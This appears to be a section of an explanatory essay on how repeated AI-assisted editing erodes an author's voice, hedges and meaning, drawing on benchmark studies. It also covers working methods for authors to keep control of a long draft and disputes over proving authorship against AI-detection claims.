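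### The missing test of an author's voice

Nobody appears to have measured directly how well a model keeps a real author's voice over many turns. The closest studies use fictional characters, a simulated student or preset styles. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tests speech by asking models to talk sadly or fast, then checking whether they still do so in later turns.

It is hard to predict whether a real author's voice would last longer. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about HAL 9000 and nothing about the woman on the bus, and her habits are subtler than pessimism. But she keeps typing messages in her own voice, which could help the model maintain it.

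Existing methods could be combined into a fairly good test. Researchers could copy her session at several points and ask each copy to write the same new paragraph from the same notes. They could then compare the results with her baseline sample, using both an authorship measure such as LUAR and readers who know her. The approach in *Style Amnesia* suggests a way to summarise the loss:

$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\max(S_1-S_j,\,0)$$

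Here $S_j$ is the similarity to her writing at checkpoint $j$, and $T$ is the number of checkpoints. If the scores are 0.80, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.65, the losses are 0.05, 0 and 0.15, which average about 0.07. The 0.82 counts as a loss of zero, so it doesn't offset the later loss.

A low score could occur because the model stopped imitating her, or because it was imitating a draft that earlier edits had already made less like her. Replacing the current draft with her original in half the copies would help distinguish these causes. If her voice came back in those copies, the edited draft would be the cause.

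## How changes accumulate in the document

A document can lose an author's voice and meaning even if the assistant forgets nothing she has told it. Each edit starts from the latest version, so a change that she misses becomes part of the text that the next edit should preserve. Suppose the woman with the bus letter asks for several rounds of tidying, and one sentence goes through these versions:

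1. "Perhaps somebody at the Town Hall thought nobody would notice."
2. "Somebody at the town hall must have thought nobody would notice."
3. "The town hall clearly thought nobody would notice."
4. "The council was counting on nobody noticing."

Each version is a passable paraphrase of the one before, but a sarcastic guess about one person has become an accusation against the whole council. Tracked changes protect against this only partly, because once the writer accepts an edit, later marks show only what has changed since.

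In an ordinary session, changes accumulate in the document while earlier instructions lose influence and the conversation is compacted. To study the accumulation separately, researchers need an assistant that works without a conversation history.

### Twenty edits without a conversation

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of files from 52 kinds of work, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and fiction. Each set contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, plus related files that the model doesn't need.

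The edits come in reversible pairs. For example, one instruction tells the model to split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and the next tells it to merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a correct answer for each edit. They ran ten pairs in a row and calculated a reconstruction score after every pair:

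$$\mathrm{RS@}k(s)=\mathrm{sim}\bigl(s,\hat{s}_{k/2}\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the original document, $k$ is the number of edits so far, and $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the document after $k/2$ pairs. The similarity runs from 0 to 1, and each kind of document has its own program to calculate it. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40%, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't affect it.

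Every edit took place in a new session, where the model received the files and one instruction but no earlier messages. Conversational drift therefore can't explain the results, and damage passed from one edit to the next only through the files.

The table gives the scores of some of the 19 models as percentages.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
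| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Early results didn't always predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but nearly 16 points apart after 20. Python code was the only kind of document that most models preserved almost perfectly. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 domains.

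Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. An author may find alterations harder to spot than deletions, since nothing is obviously missing.

Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for the strongest models of late 2026. They probably do better, since the tested version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% and the tested version of GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%.

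### Why the losses don't compound evenly

Claude Opus 4.6 kept 94.2% of the content through the first pair of edits. If it had kept the same share of what remained each time, its score after ten pairs would have been:

$$0.942^{10}\approx 0.55$$

The measured score was 73.1%. Claude lost 20.5 points over the first five pairs and 6.4 over the last five, so the loss slowed.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the errors occur. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in a single pair of edits. These failures caused about 80% of the total loss across models and 86% of Claude's, while many other pairs did almost no damage.

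Large failures alone don't explain the slowdown, however. With Claude, 13.7% of runs had a critical failure in the first pair. If every run had faced that same risk in every pair, about 77% would have had at least one critical failure by the tenth, but only 49.7% did. Some combinations of document and edit are therefore probably much riskier than others.

A simple example shows how this would slow the average loss. If 70% of documents never lost anything and the other 30% lost 19.3% of their remaining content in each pair of edits, the average score would be 94.2% after one pair and 73.5% after ten, close to Claude's results. The vulnerable documents would lose most of their content early, and the average would then fall more slowly. Real documents don't divide this neatly, and repeated edits may also contribute to the slowing. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits available, so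 the researchers repeated some of them, and a document that came through an edit intact once may be likely to do so again.

An author therefore can't use the average to predict what will happen to her own document. It might stay nearly intact through 20 edits or lose a third of its content in one of them. Slower losses can also add up. In runs of 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% at the end, and the decline had not completely levelled off.

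### Tools and longer documents

In the main experiment, the models had to write out the modified files in full. To see whether more targeted edits would do less damage, the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The final scores of all four fell, by an average of 6 points. GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

One reason is that the models often wrote the files out anyway. GPT-5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits and wrote out files for 49%. Using tools also meant processing two to five times as much text, which can make models less accurate. The tasks were also unusually demanding, because they involved reorganising whole documents, which a short program couldn't do. The result is therefore poor evidence against using find-and-replace to change one word in a letter.

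After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by roughly 0.7 points after two edits but 3.6 points after 20. If prose behaves similarly, repeated edits to the whole file are riskier for a long report than for the woman's letter. Removing the unnecessary files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

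None of these scores measures voice, so a document can score well even if it no longer sounds like its author. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from May 2026, explains that the scoring focuses on changes in content rather than superficial differences in style. The benchmark also leaves out requests such as "improve the writing style", because no instruction could reliably reverse them.

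### Whether repeated rewriting ever settles

The paraphrasing experiments by Tripto and colleagues come closer to measuring voice, though they date from 2023. Nearly all of the change came in the first of three rounds of ChatGPT paraphrasing, when a classifier's score for identifying the original source fell from 0.77 to 0.33. The next two rounds lowered it only to 0.29. The first-round drop was larger for informal writing than for formal writing, from 0.82 to 0.32 on Reddit posts and from 0.77 to 0.43 on scientific abstracts.

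The later rounds did little because the text had already taken on ChatGPT's style. Pegasus, a program that paraphrases one sentence at a time, removed less of the original style. The score fell to 0.55 after one round and 0.47 after three.

Neither these experiments nor those by Malik and Awan, who tested only a single rewrite, show how an individual's voice changes from round to round.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, tested a newer model over more rounds. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference ten times each, with instructions to improve the writing and preserve every claim and number. They then measured how much of the text changed in each revision, and found that this curve fitted the average closely:

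$$\Delta_t\approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t}+0.007$$

According to the curve, the first revision ($t=0$) changes about 6.6% of the text, the second about 3.0% and the fourth about 1.1%. After that, the model mostly makes tiny adjustments. With randomness set to zero, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared three versions of ten abstracts. It chose the final version every time and rated all ten as having kept their meaning. No human readers took part, and conference abstracts leave little room for a personal voice. A lack of further changes doesn't prove that the text is still faithful to the original. The text stops changing when the model finds nothing more to improve, which could happen long after it has stopped sounding like the author.

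Paraphrasing behaves differently because the model has to keep changing the words. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had texts paraphrased 15 times in succession and found that each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. One original sentence described the filibuster, a way of delaying votes in the US Senate, as stopping 51 senators "from steamrolling the opposition". The model came to alternate between two stock verbs and didn't return to "steamrolling". By the seventh round, the senators were "dominating the minority"; they were "overpowering" it in the eighth and "dominating" it again in the ninth.

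The pattern persisted across four models and several differently worded prompts. An author who takes her draft to a second assistant may therefore get different wording that is no closer to her own.

The type of request also affects how strongly texts move toward a common form. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through chains of 50 steps, asking older models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tracked length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language). Open-ended instructions pulled these properties toward a common level more strongly than constrained ones did, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. Results after one step often differed from those later in the chain, so testing a single rewrite can miss a bias that builds up over many.

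### Hedges that don't come back

How certain a text sounds can keep changing after its style has mostly settled. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five models paraphrased sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports up to five times. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each version or the original sounded more certain. In a check with 129 people, its judgements matched the group's average better than a typical individual's did.

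Most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first round, but the medical sentences kept gaining certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed roughly flat. The total would have reached 67% if each round had affected a fifth of the sentences still unchanged, so some sentences seem more vulnerable than others, as with the DELEGATE-52 documents.

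One likely reason the changes go in only one direction is that a model receives only the latest version. Once "possibly" has been deleted, nothing in the sentence shows that the writer was unsure or prompts the model to restore the word. The medical sentences also had more hedges to lose, with 4.84 markers of certainty or doubt per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific ones. Belem and colleagues chose half the medical sentences because they contained such markers, so these rates may not apply to ordinary writing.

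Stronger models don't necessarily solve the problem. After a single paraphrase, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the medical sentences, compared with 29% for the much smaller Haiku. Less randomness may not help either. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly studied chains of translations, reports that controlling the temperature and restricting the prompt can reduce distortion. But Belem and colleagues found that turning randomness off made changes in certainty more common, mostly because more sentences became more certain.

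In a separate test on scientific sentences, about 40% of the paraphrases changed the level of certainty even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve it. The prompt did make increases and decreases about equally common. Balanced errors might partly cancel out over a long session, but this test covered only one round.

### When the author steps in between edits

No one corrected the text during most of these experiments. Microsoft Research describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says that commercial products can reduce the damage with their own checks. An author who reads her document after each edit would probably notice a critical failure that removed half a chapter, but she is less likely to notice a missing "perhaps", especially if she has read the paragraph many times.

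Small corrections may not be enough to stop the drift. Wang and colleagues changed 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms hardly disturbed the repeating pattern, while moving words around disturbed it more. But these changes were random. An author who restores her own phrases might have more effect, particularly if she also tells the assistant to leave them alone.

Even edits that are individually correct can move a document away from its purpose. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) put documents through ten steps of five edits each. Of the three models tested, all now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but it added so much text that the meaning drifted and people rated the results lower. GPT-4o made fewer correct edits but changed the documents more cautiously, and its improvements held up better. The raters compared the revised documents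 with the originals, a comparison an author doesn't make when checking only the latest tracked changes.

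## Working methods that keep a long draft the author's own

The most useful working method is for the author to write a draft, however rough, before consulting the assistant, so that she has an original of her own to compare with the revised text. Researchers have tested a few of the methods in this section directly. Others are inferred from experiments on related problems, and several are editors' customs applied to AI assistants.

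### Writing first and consulting second

Writing a draft before asking the assistant for text mainly protects the author's intent. Bhat and colleagues found that once a suggestion appears, people consider whether they agree with it instead of asking what they think. Drafting first lets the author work out her own view. The draft can be a page of blunt notes, as long as it includes her main claims and how sure she is of each. The assistant's first job is then to criticise her draft rather than write its own.

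The evidence that writing the first draft oneself preserves an author's voice is mostly indirect. *TombWriter* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Chan in which people who refined a model's draft stayed close to it and produced more similar results, which was especially bad for experts. But in Röttger and colleagues' main study, people wrote their own paragraphs first and still usually preferred the AI version. An author who writes her own draft has something to compare the AI version with, but she still needs to make the comparison.

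If she wants ideas as well as criticism, an outline may influence her wording less than a finished answer. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and do two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. For the analytical task, the suggestion was a complete answer. For the creative task, it was a five-point outline. The researchers then measured how closely each response resembled the suggestion in wording, grammatical structure, meaning and tone. For wording they used Jaccard similarity:

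$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct words in the two texts. "The council botched the timetable" and "The council bungled the timetable" share three of five distinct words, so they score 0.6.

Any two answers to the same question share some words, so Welzel and Vincent also scored the responses of people who hadn't seen the suggestion. Seeing the complete answer raised the average overlap from 0.104 to 0.128, or about 0.9 standard deviations, and also brought structure and tone closer to the suggestion. Seeing the outline raised it only from 0.082 to 0.087, which could easily be chance, although tone still moved closer.

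The researchers call their tests exploratory. They tested outlines only on the creative task and complete answers only on the analytical one, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than the type of help. An outline can also supply a writer's whole argument without changing her wording much. In 28 of the 47 reflections on assisted tasks, participants said they would have answered differently without the suggestion.

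### Telling the assistant more

Authors who want the assistant to write the draft can still put more of themselves into the request. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* tested two ways to encourage this. In the first experiment, 29 people wrote prompts for short stories about three given nouns, and GPT-4.5 wrote the stories. With the ordinary interface, they could send a prompt of any length immediately. To send a prompt under 150 words with the other two, they had to hold down the button for up to a minute in one, or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times in the other. Shorter prompts took longer to send. The table gives the median results, with all ratings from 0 to 100.

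| | Ordinary | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Feeling of ownership | 28 | 41 | 47.5 |
| Effort | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Frustration | 1 | 10 | 6 |

Participants' sense of ownership correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.50) than with prompt length (0.28). People may have felt the story was theirs partly because they had worked for it, as one participant said of the slider. Everyone used the ordinary interface first, so practice could also explain some of the gain.

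In a second experiment, 30 other people also saw AI-written questions about their story, such as how the characters' relationship affects it. The median prompt grew to about 150 words under both techniques, but ownership was not reliably higher than in the first experiment.

GPT-4.5 wrote every sentence of these stories, so the participants' stronger feeling of ownership doesn't mean the stories sounded like them. In Andersson and Elmqvist's program, TombWriter, users build a lasting plan of characters, scenes and individual actions, and a model turns the plan into prose. Five experienced writers who used it for three days regarded the stories as their own but reported losing their voice. A detailed brief therefore seems to protect intent better than voice.

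### Limiting what the assistant may change

An author who asks an assistant to "improve this" lets it decide how much to change. If she names the level of edit, as editors do, she makes that decision herself, which helps protect her voice and intent. She might write, "Correct spelling, punctuation and grammar. Leave the wording and every 'perhaps' alone. List anything else you would change, but don't change it."

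Tests by Malik and Awan and by Abdulhai and colleagues directly support this method, at least for single edits. In both, grammar corrections changed texts far less than heavier edits did. But one grammar correction still deleted a "perhaps", so the author needs to see what has changed.

An author can ask the assistant to propose changes instead of regenerating the text. In a chat, the assistant gives a numbered list with the old words, the new words and the reason for each change. The author then makes the changes she wants herself. This prevents incidental rewording, as long as nobody pastes in a whole new version, but it doesn't guarantee that she will judge each proposal well.

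*Who Owns the Text?* tested a similarly limited editor. Suggestions appeared only when the writer asked for one, were no longer than a sentence, and stayed grey until the writer accepted them. Each of the 176 participants wrote a business email without AI, a project proposal with suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from the same model presented as "Emma", a style coach. For half of them, GPT-4o had first listed five style features from a sample of their writing to guide the suggestions.

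The AI wrote about 30% of the text in the assisted tasks. On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Participants found the assisted tasks less demanding and made fewer edits. Quality ratings were broadly similar, although the proposals scored slightly lower than the emails. The style sample raised ownership by 0.43 points and the AI's share of the text by five percentage points, without affecting quality.

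The limits on suggestions didn't prevent the loss of ownership. They may have reduced it, but the study can't show this because every assisted text was written under them. It also compared different kinds of text, and people may feel differently about an email than about a proposal, whoever writes them. The longer-prompts paper cites two tests that are more direct. Dhillon and colleagues found that paragraph-length suggestions reduced ownership more than sentence-length ones. Lehmann and colleagues found that people felt more ownership when they put suggestions into the text themselves than when the software did it.

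The benefit of the style sample is also hard to interpret, because the texts felt more like the writers' own even though they contained more of the AI's wording. The researchers present the suggestion "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact" as a good match for one participant's style. It may have matched, since the participant's sample was a graduate school application, but the sentence is generic enough that it could have come from almost anyone's cover letter.

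### Queries, style sheets and fresh sessions

Queries, a practice borrowed from editing, protect meaning where the assistant would otherwise guess. The author can tell it to ask before changing a number, a name, who did what or how certain a sentence sounds, and to collect its questions at the end of each reply. Andersson and Elmqvist cite a study by Masson and colleagues in which writers preferred tools that point out inconsistencies to tools that rewrite the text. This preference doesn't show whether queries preserve meaning. An assistant can also miss a doubtful change, so it helps to list the words it must always ask about.

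A style sheet, another editors' tool, protects decisions that the assistant might lose track of in a long session. The author keeps it in a separate file and pastes it into the conversation every few turns, and always after compaction. The case for repeating it is inferred from experiments with fictional characters, in which specific corrections worked better than general reminders to stay in character. An entry such as "You have started writing 'cannot'; I write 'can't'" will therefore probably work better than "keep my voice". The sheet should also include a few of the author's own paragraphs, since no description can replace her exact wording.

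Starting each pass in a new chat, with the current draft, the style sheet and one task, keeps old requests and rejected versions out of the context window. The benefit is also inferred, partly from Laban and colleagues' finding that models did much better when they received all their instructions at once. But in their later experiment with DELEGATE-52, documents still deteriorated even though every edit used a new session. A new session can prevent drift in the conversation but can't undo changes already in the draft.

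### Checking against the baseline and the first draft

To catch changes that build up in the document, the author needs to compare it with a baseline sample of her writing, to see whether it still has her habits, and with her first draft, to see what has happened to each claim. A word processor can mark every difference between two files, including changes she accepted ten turns ago.

The support is again mostly an inference from the fact that people miss changes when they judge only the latest version, and that small changes accumulate. Welzel and Vincent tried a related idea with an editor. Users paste the AI output they have consulted into a side panel, and bars rise or fall as they write to show how similar their draft is to that output.

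Four students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One saw a bar jump after pasting in some AI text and found that useful. Another tried to make the bars go down. A third decided there was room to rely on the AI more. A test with four people is too small to show whether the editor improves writing, and a writer could lower the word-overlap score by swapping in synonyms while keeping the AI's argument. The bars also compare the draft with the AI's text, whereas an author trying to keep her voice needs to know how close the draft still is to her own writing.

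### A 5,000-word essay over 20 turns

Suppose a local magazine asks the woman with the bus letter for a 5,000-word essay. She writes a full draft and saves a copy that she won't edit. She also collects three older pieces she wrote without AI, and lists her main claims in a sentence each, noting how sure she is. Her style sheet reads:

- Keep contractions, "botched", and "Well," at the start of a sentence.
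- Write "the 14", never "Route 14". Use numerals from 10 upwards.
- Ask before changing a number, a date, a name, who is to blame, or any "perhaps", "probably" or "I think".
- Don't add facts, examples, feelings or closing summaries.
- Match the two paragraphs below, which are from my first draft.

She starts a new session for each kind of work, pastes in the sheet at the start and again halfway through longer sessions, and saves a copy of the essay after every turn.

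In turns 1 to 4, the assistant only criticises. It points out that she blames the council for both ignoring passengers and giving in to them, and she drops the second charge. At the first checkpoint, she compares the draft with her list of claims and crosses that charge out. She now uses the updated list to check what the essay claims, and still uses the first draft to check how it sounds.

Turns 5 to 10 are for line editing, about 800 words at a time, with every change proposed as a numbered replacement. At the second checkpoint, she marks all the differences from the first draft and reads each one that affects a listed claim. She also counts a few habits, as she does at every checkpoint:

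| Version | Hedges | Contractions | Average words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 34 | 96 | 12.6 |
| After turn 4 | 33 | 95 | 12.5 |
| After turn 10 | 31 | 91 | 13.1 |
| After turn 16 | 19 | 58 | 16.8 |
| After turn 20 | 31 | 90 | 13.2 |

In turns 11 to 16, she asks for cuts and smoother links between sections. By the third checkpoint, the essay has drifted from her usual style. Its sentences average about 17 words, which is 1.6 standard deviations above the average in her older pieces (12 words, with a standard deviation of 3). It has also lost more than a third of its hedges since turn 10.

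The counts aren't proof that anything is wrong, but they give her reason to look closely. She finds that at turn 13 the assistant sent back whole sections instead of replacements, and that she pasted them in. "Perhaps somebody at the Town Hall thought nobody would notice" has become "The council was counting on nobody noticing."

The author had decided beforehand to restore a single paragraph if one claim in it changed, and to return to the last good version if the problem ran through several sections. This problem runs through several sections, so she goes back to the version saved after turn 12. From the later turns, she keeps only a corrected date and one cut, which she makes again by hand.

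In turns 17 and 18, she asks the assistant to mark where a reader might lose track of the argument, then writes the linking sentences herself. Turns 19 and 20 are for proofreading. At the last checkpoint, she compares the essay with the first draft and the list of claims again. Her sister also reads it, without knowing which paragraphs have changed, and marks anything that doesn't sound like the author.

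### What these methods cost

This takes the woman extra time. If each of the six line-editing turns produced 25 proposals, she would have 150 decisions to make, which would take nearly 40 minutes at 15 seconds each. Rereading the essay at four checkpoints would take well over an hour more. AI help doesn't necessarily save that much time. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, people with a suggestion took 18.2 minutes on the analytical task and people without one took 15.2, although the difference could be due to chance.

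Asking an author to make too many decisions can also defeat the purpose, because she may start accepting proposals unread, as one of Bhat and colleagues' participants did with autocomplete. It would be better for the assistant to ask fewer, larger questions about meaning and to correct obvious spelling mistakes without asking.

The result will probably also be less polished. Röttger and colleagues' reranking made paragraphs more faithful, but writers liked them less. Some authors would give up a little of their voice for smoother prose, which is sensible for a routine email but harder to justify for an essay that accuses a council of wrongdoing.

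### Records of who wrote what

The copies an author saves to protect her text don't always help her prove that she wrote it. In November 2026 they didn't help Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. Her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, had already sold in some countries when a British publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram, an AI detection program, which flagged AI-generated text.

O'Connor Mertens had supplied eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans, her agent wrote in a letter to colleagues that Kathleen Schmidt reposted on Substack. The agent had earlier run portions of the novel through two other detectors, and both classified them as human-written. O'Connor Mertens said she had used Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools but no language model. The agent stopped representing her, and the agency began cancelling the deals. The Bookseller's *Author denies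 allegations she used AI to write book* reports that O'Connor Mertens denies using AI to write the novel and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research demonstrate this.

The detector results don't necessarily conflict, since the agent had tested only portions of the book. But the drafts couldn't settle the question either. As Friedman (2026) explains in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, an author who is stuck can give an assistant all her drafts and notes, have it repair the plot or the pacing, and save the result as the next draft. Drafts are therefore consistent with both unaided work and heavy AI use. They can even count against an author. Friedman reports that the novelist Thélyson Orélien lost his Canadian publisher after it found evidence of AI use in early versions of his manuscript.

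Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, urges writers to keep an audit trail. His main example is Jerry Falade, whose crime novel had reportedly drawn an offer of more than two million dollars. Falade's agents withdrew the book in July 2026 because they could no longer establish how it had been written. Falade denies using AI, and his records included time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). To Vima reports that his agents still said they couldn't verify that he had written the whole book himself. The case shows why authors want such records, but it is poor evidence that they work.

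Drafts, chat logs and keystroke logs can each support some claims about how a text was written, but none can prove that the author never used AI. A reliably dated draft shows that a passage existed by a certain day. A complete chat log shows what the assistant wrote in that session, but not whether the author opened another one. A keystroke log shows that somebody typed the words, but that person may have been copying them from another screen.

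Records are more useful to an author who is open about the help she had, because they can support a specific statement, such as that the assistant only proofread the last three chapters. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* says that publishers have already cancelled several books over suspected AI text and that the Guild asks authors to be transparent about their use of AI.

The author needs much less proof for her own purposes, since she only has to find out where a sentence came from, which people easily forget within a week. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* made this difficult because accepted suggestions turned black, like the rest of the text. Its designers suggest that future tools should permanently mark AI-written passages. Until they do, she can search her saved copies for "counting on nobody noticing" and find the turn in which it first appeared.
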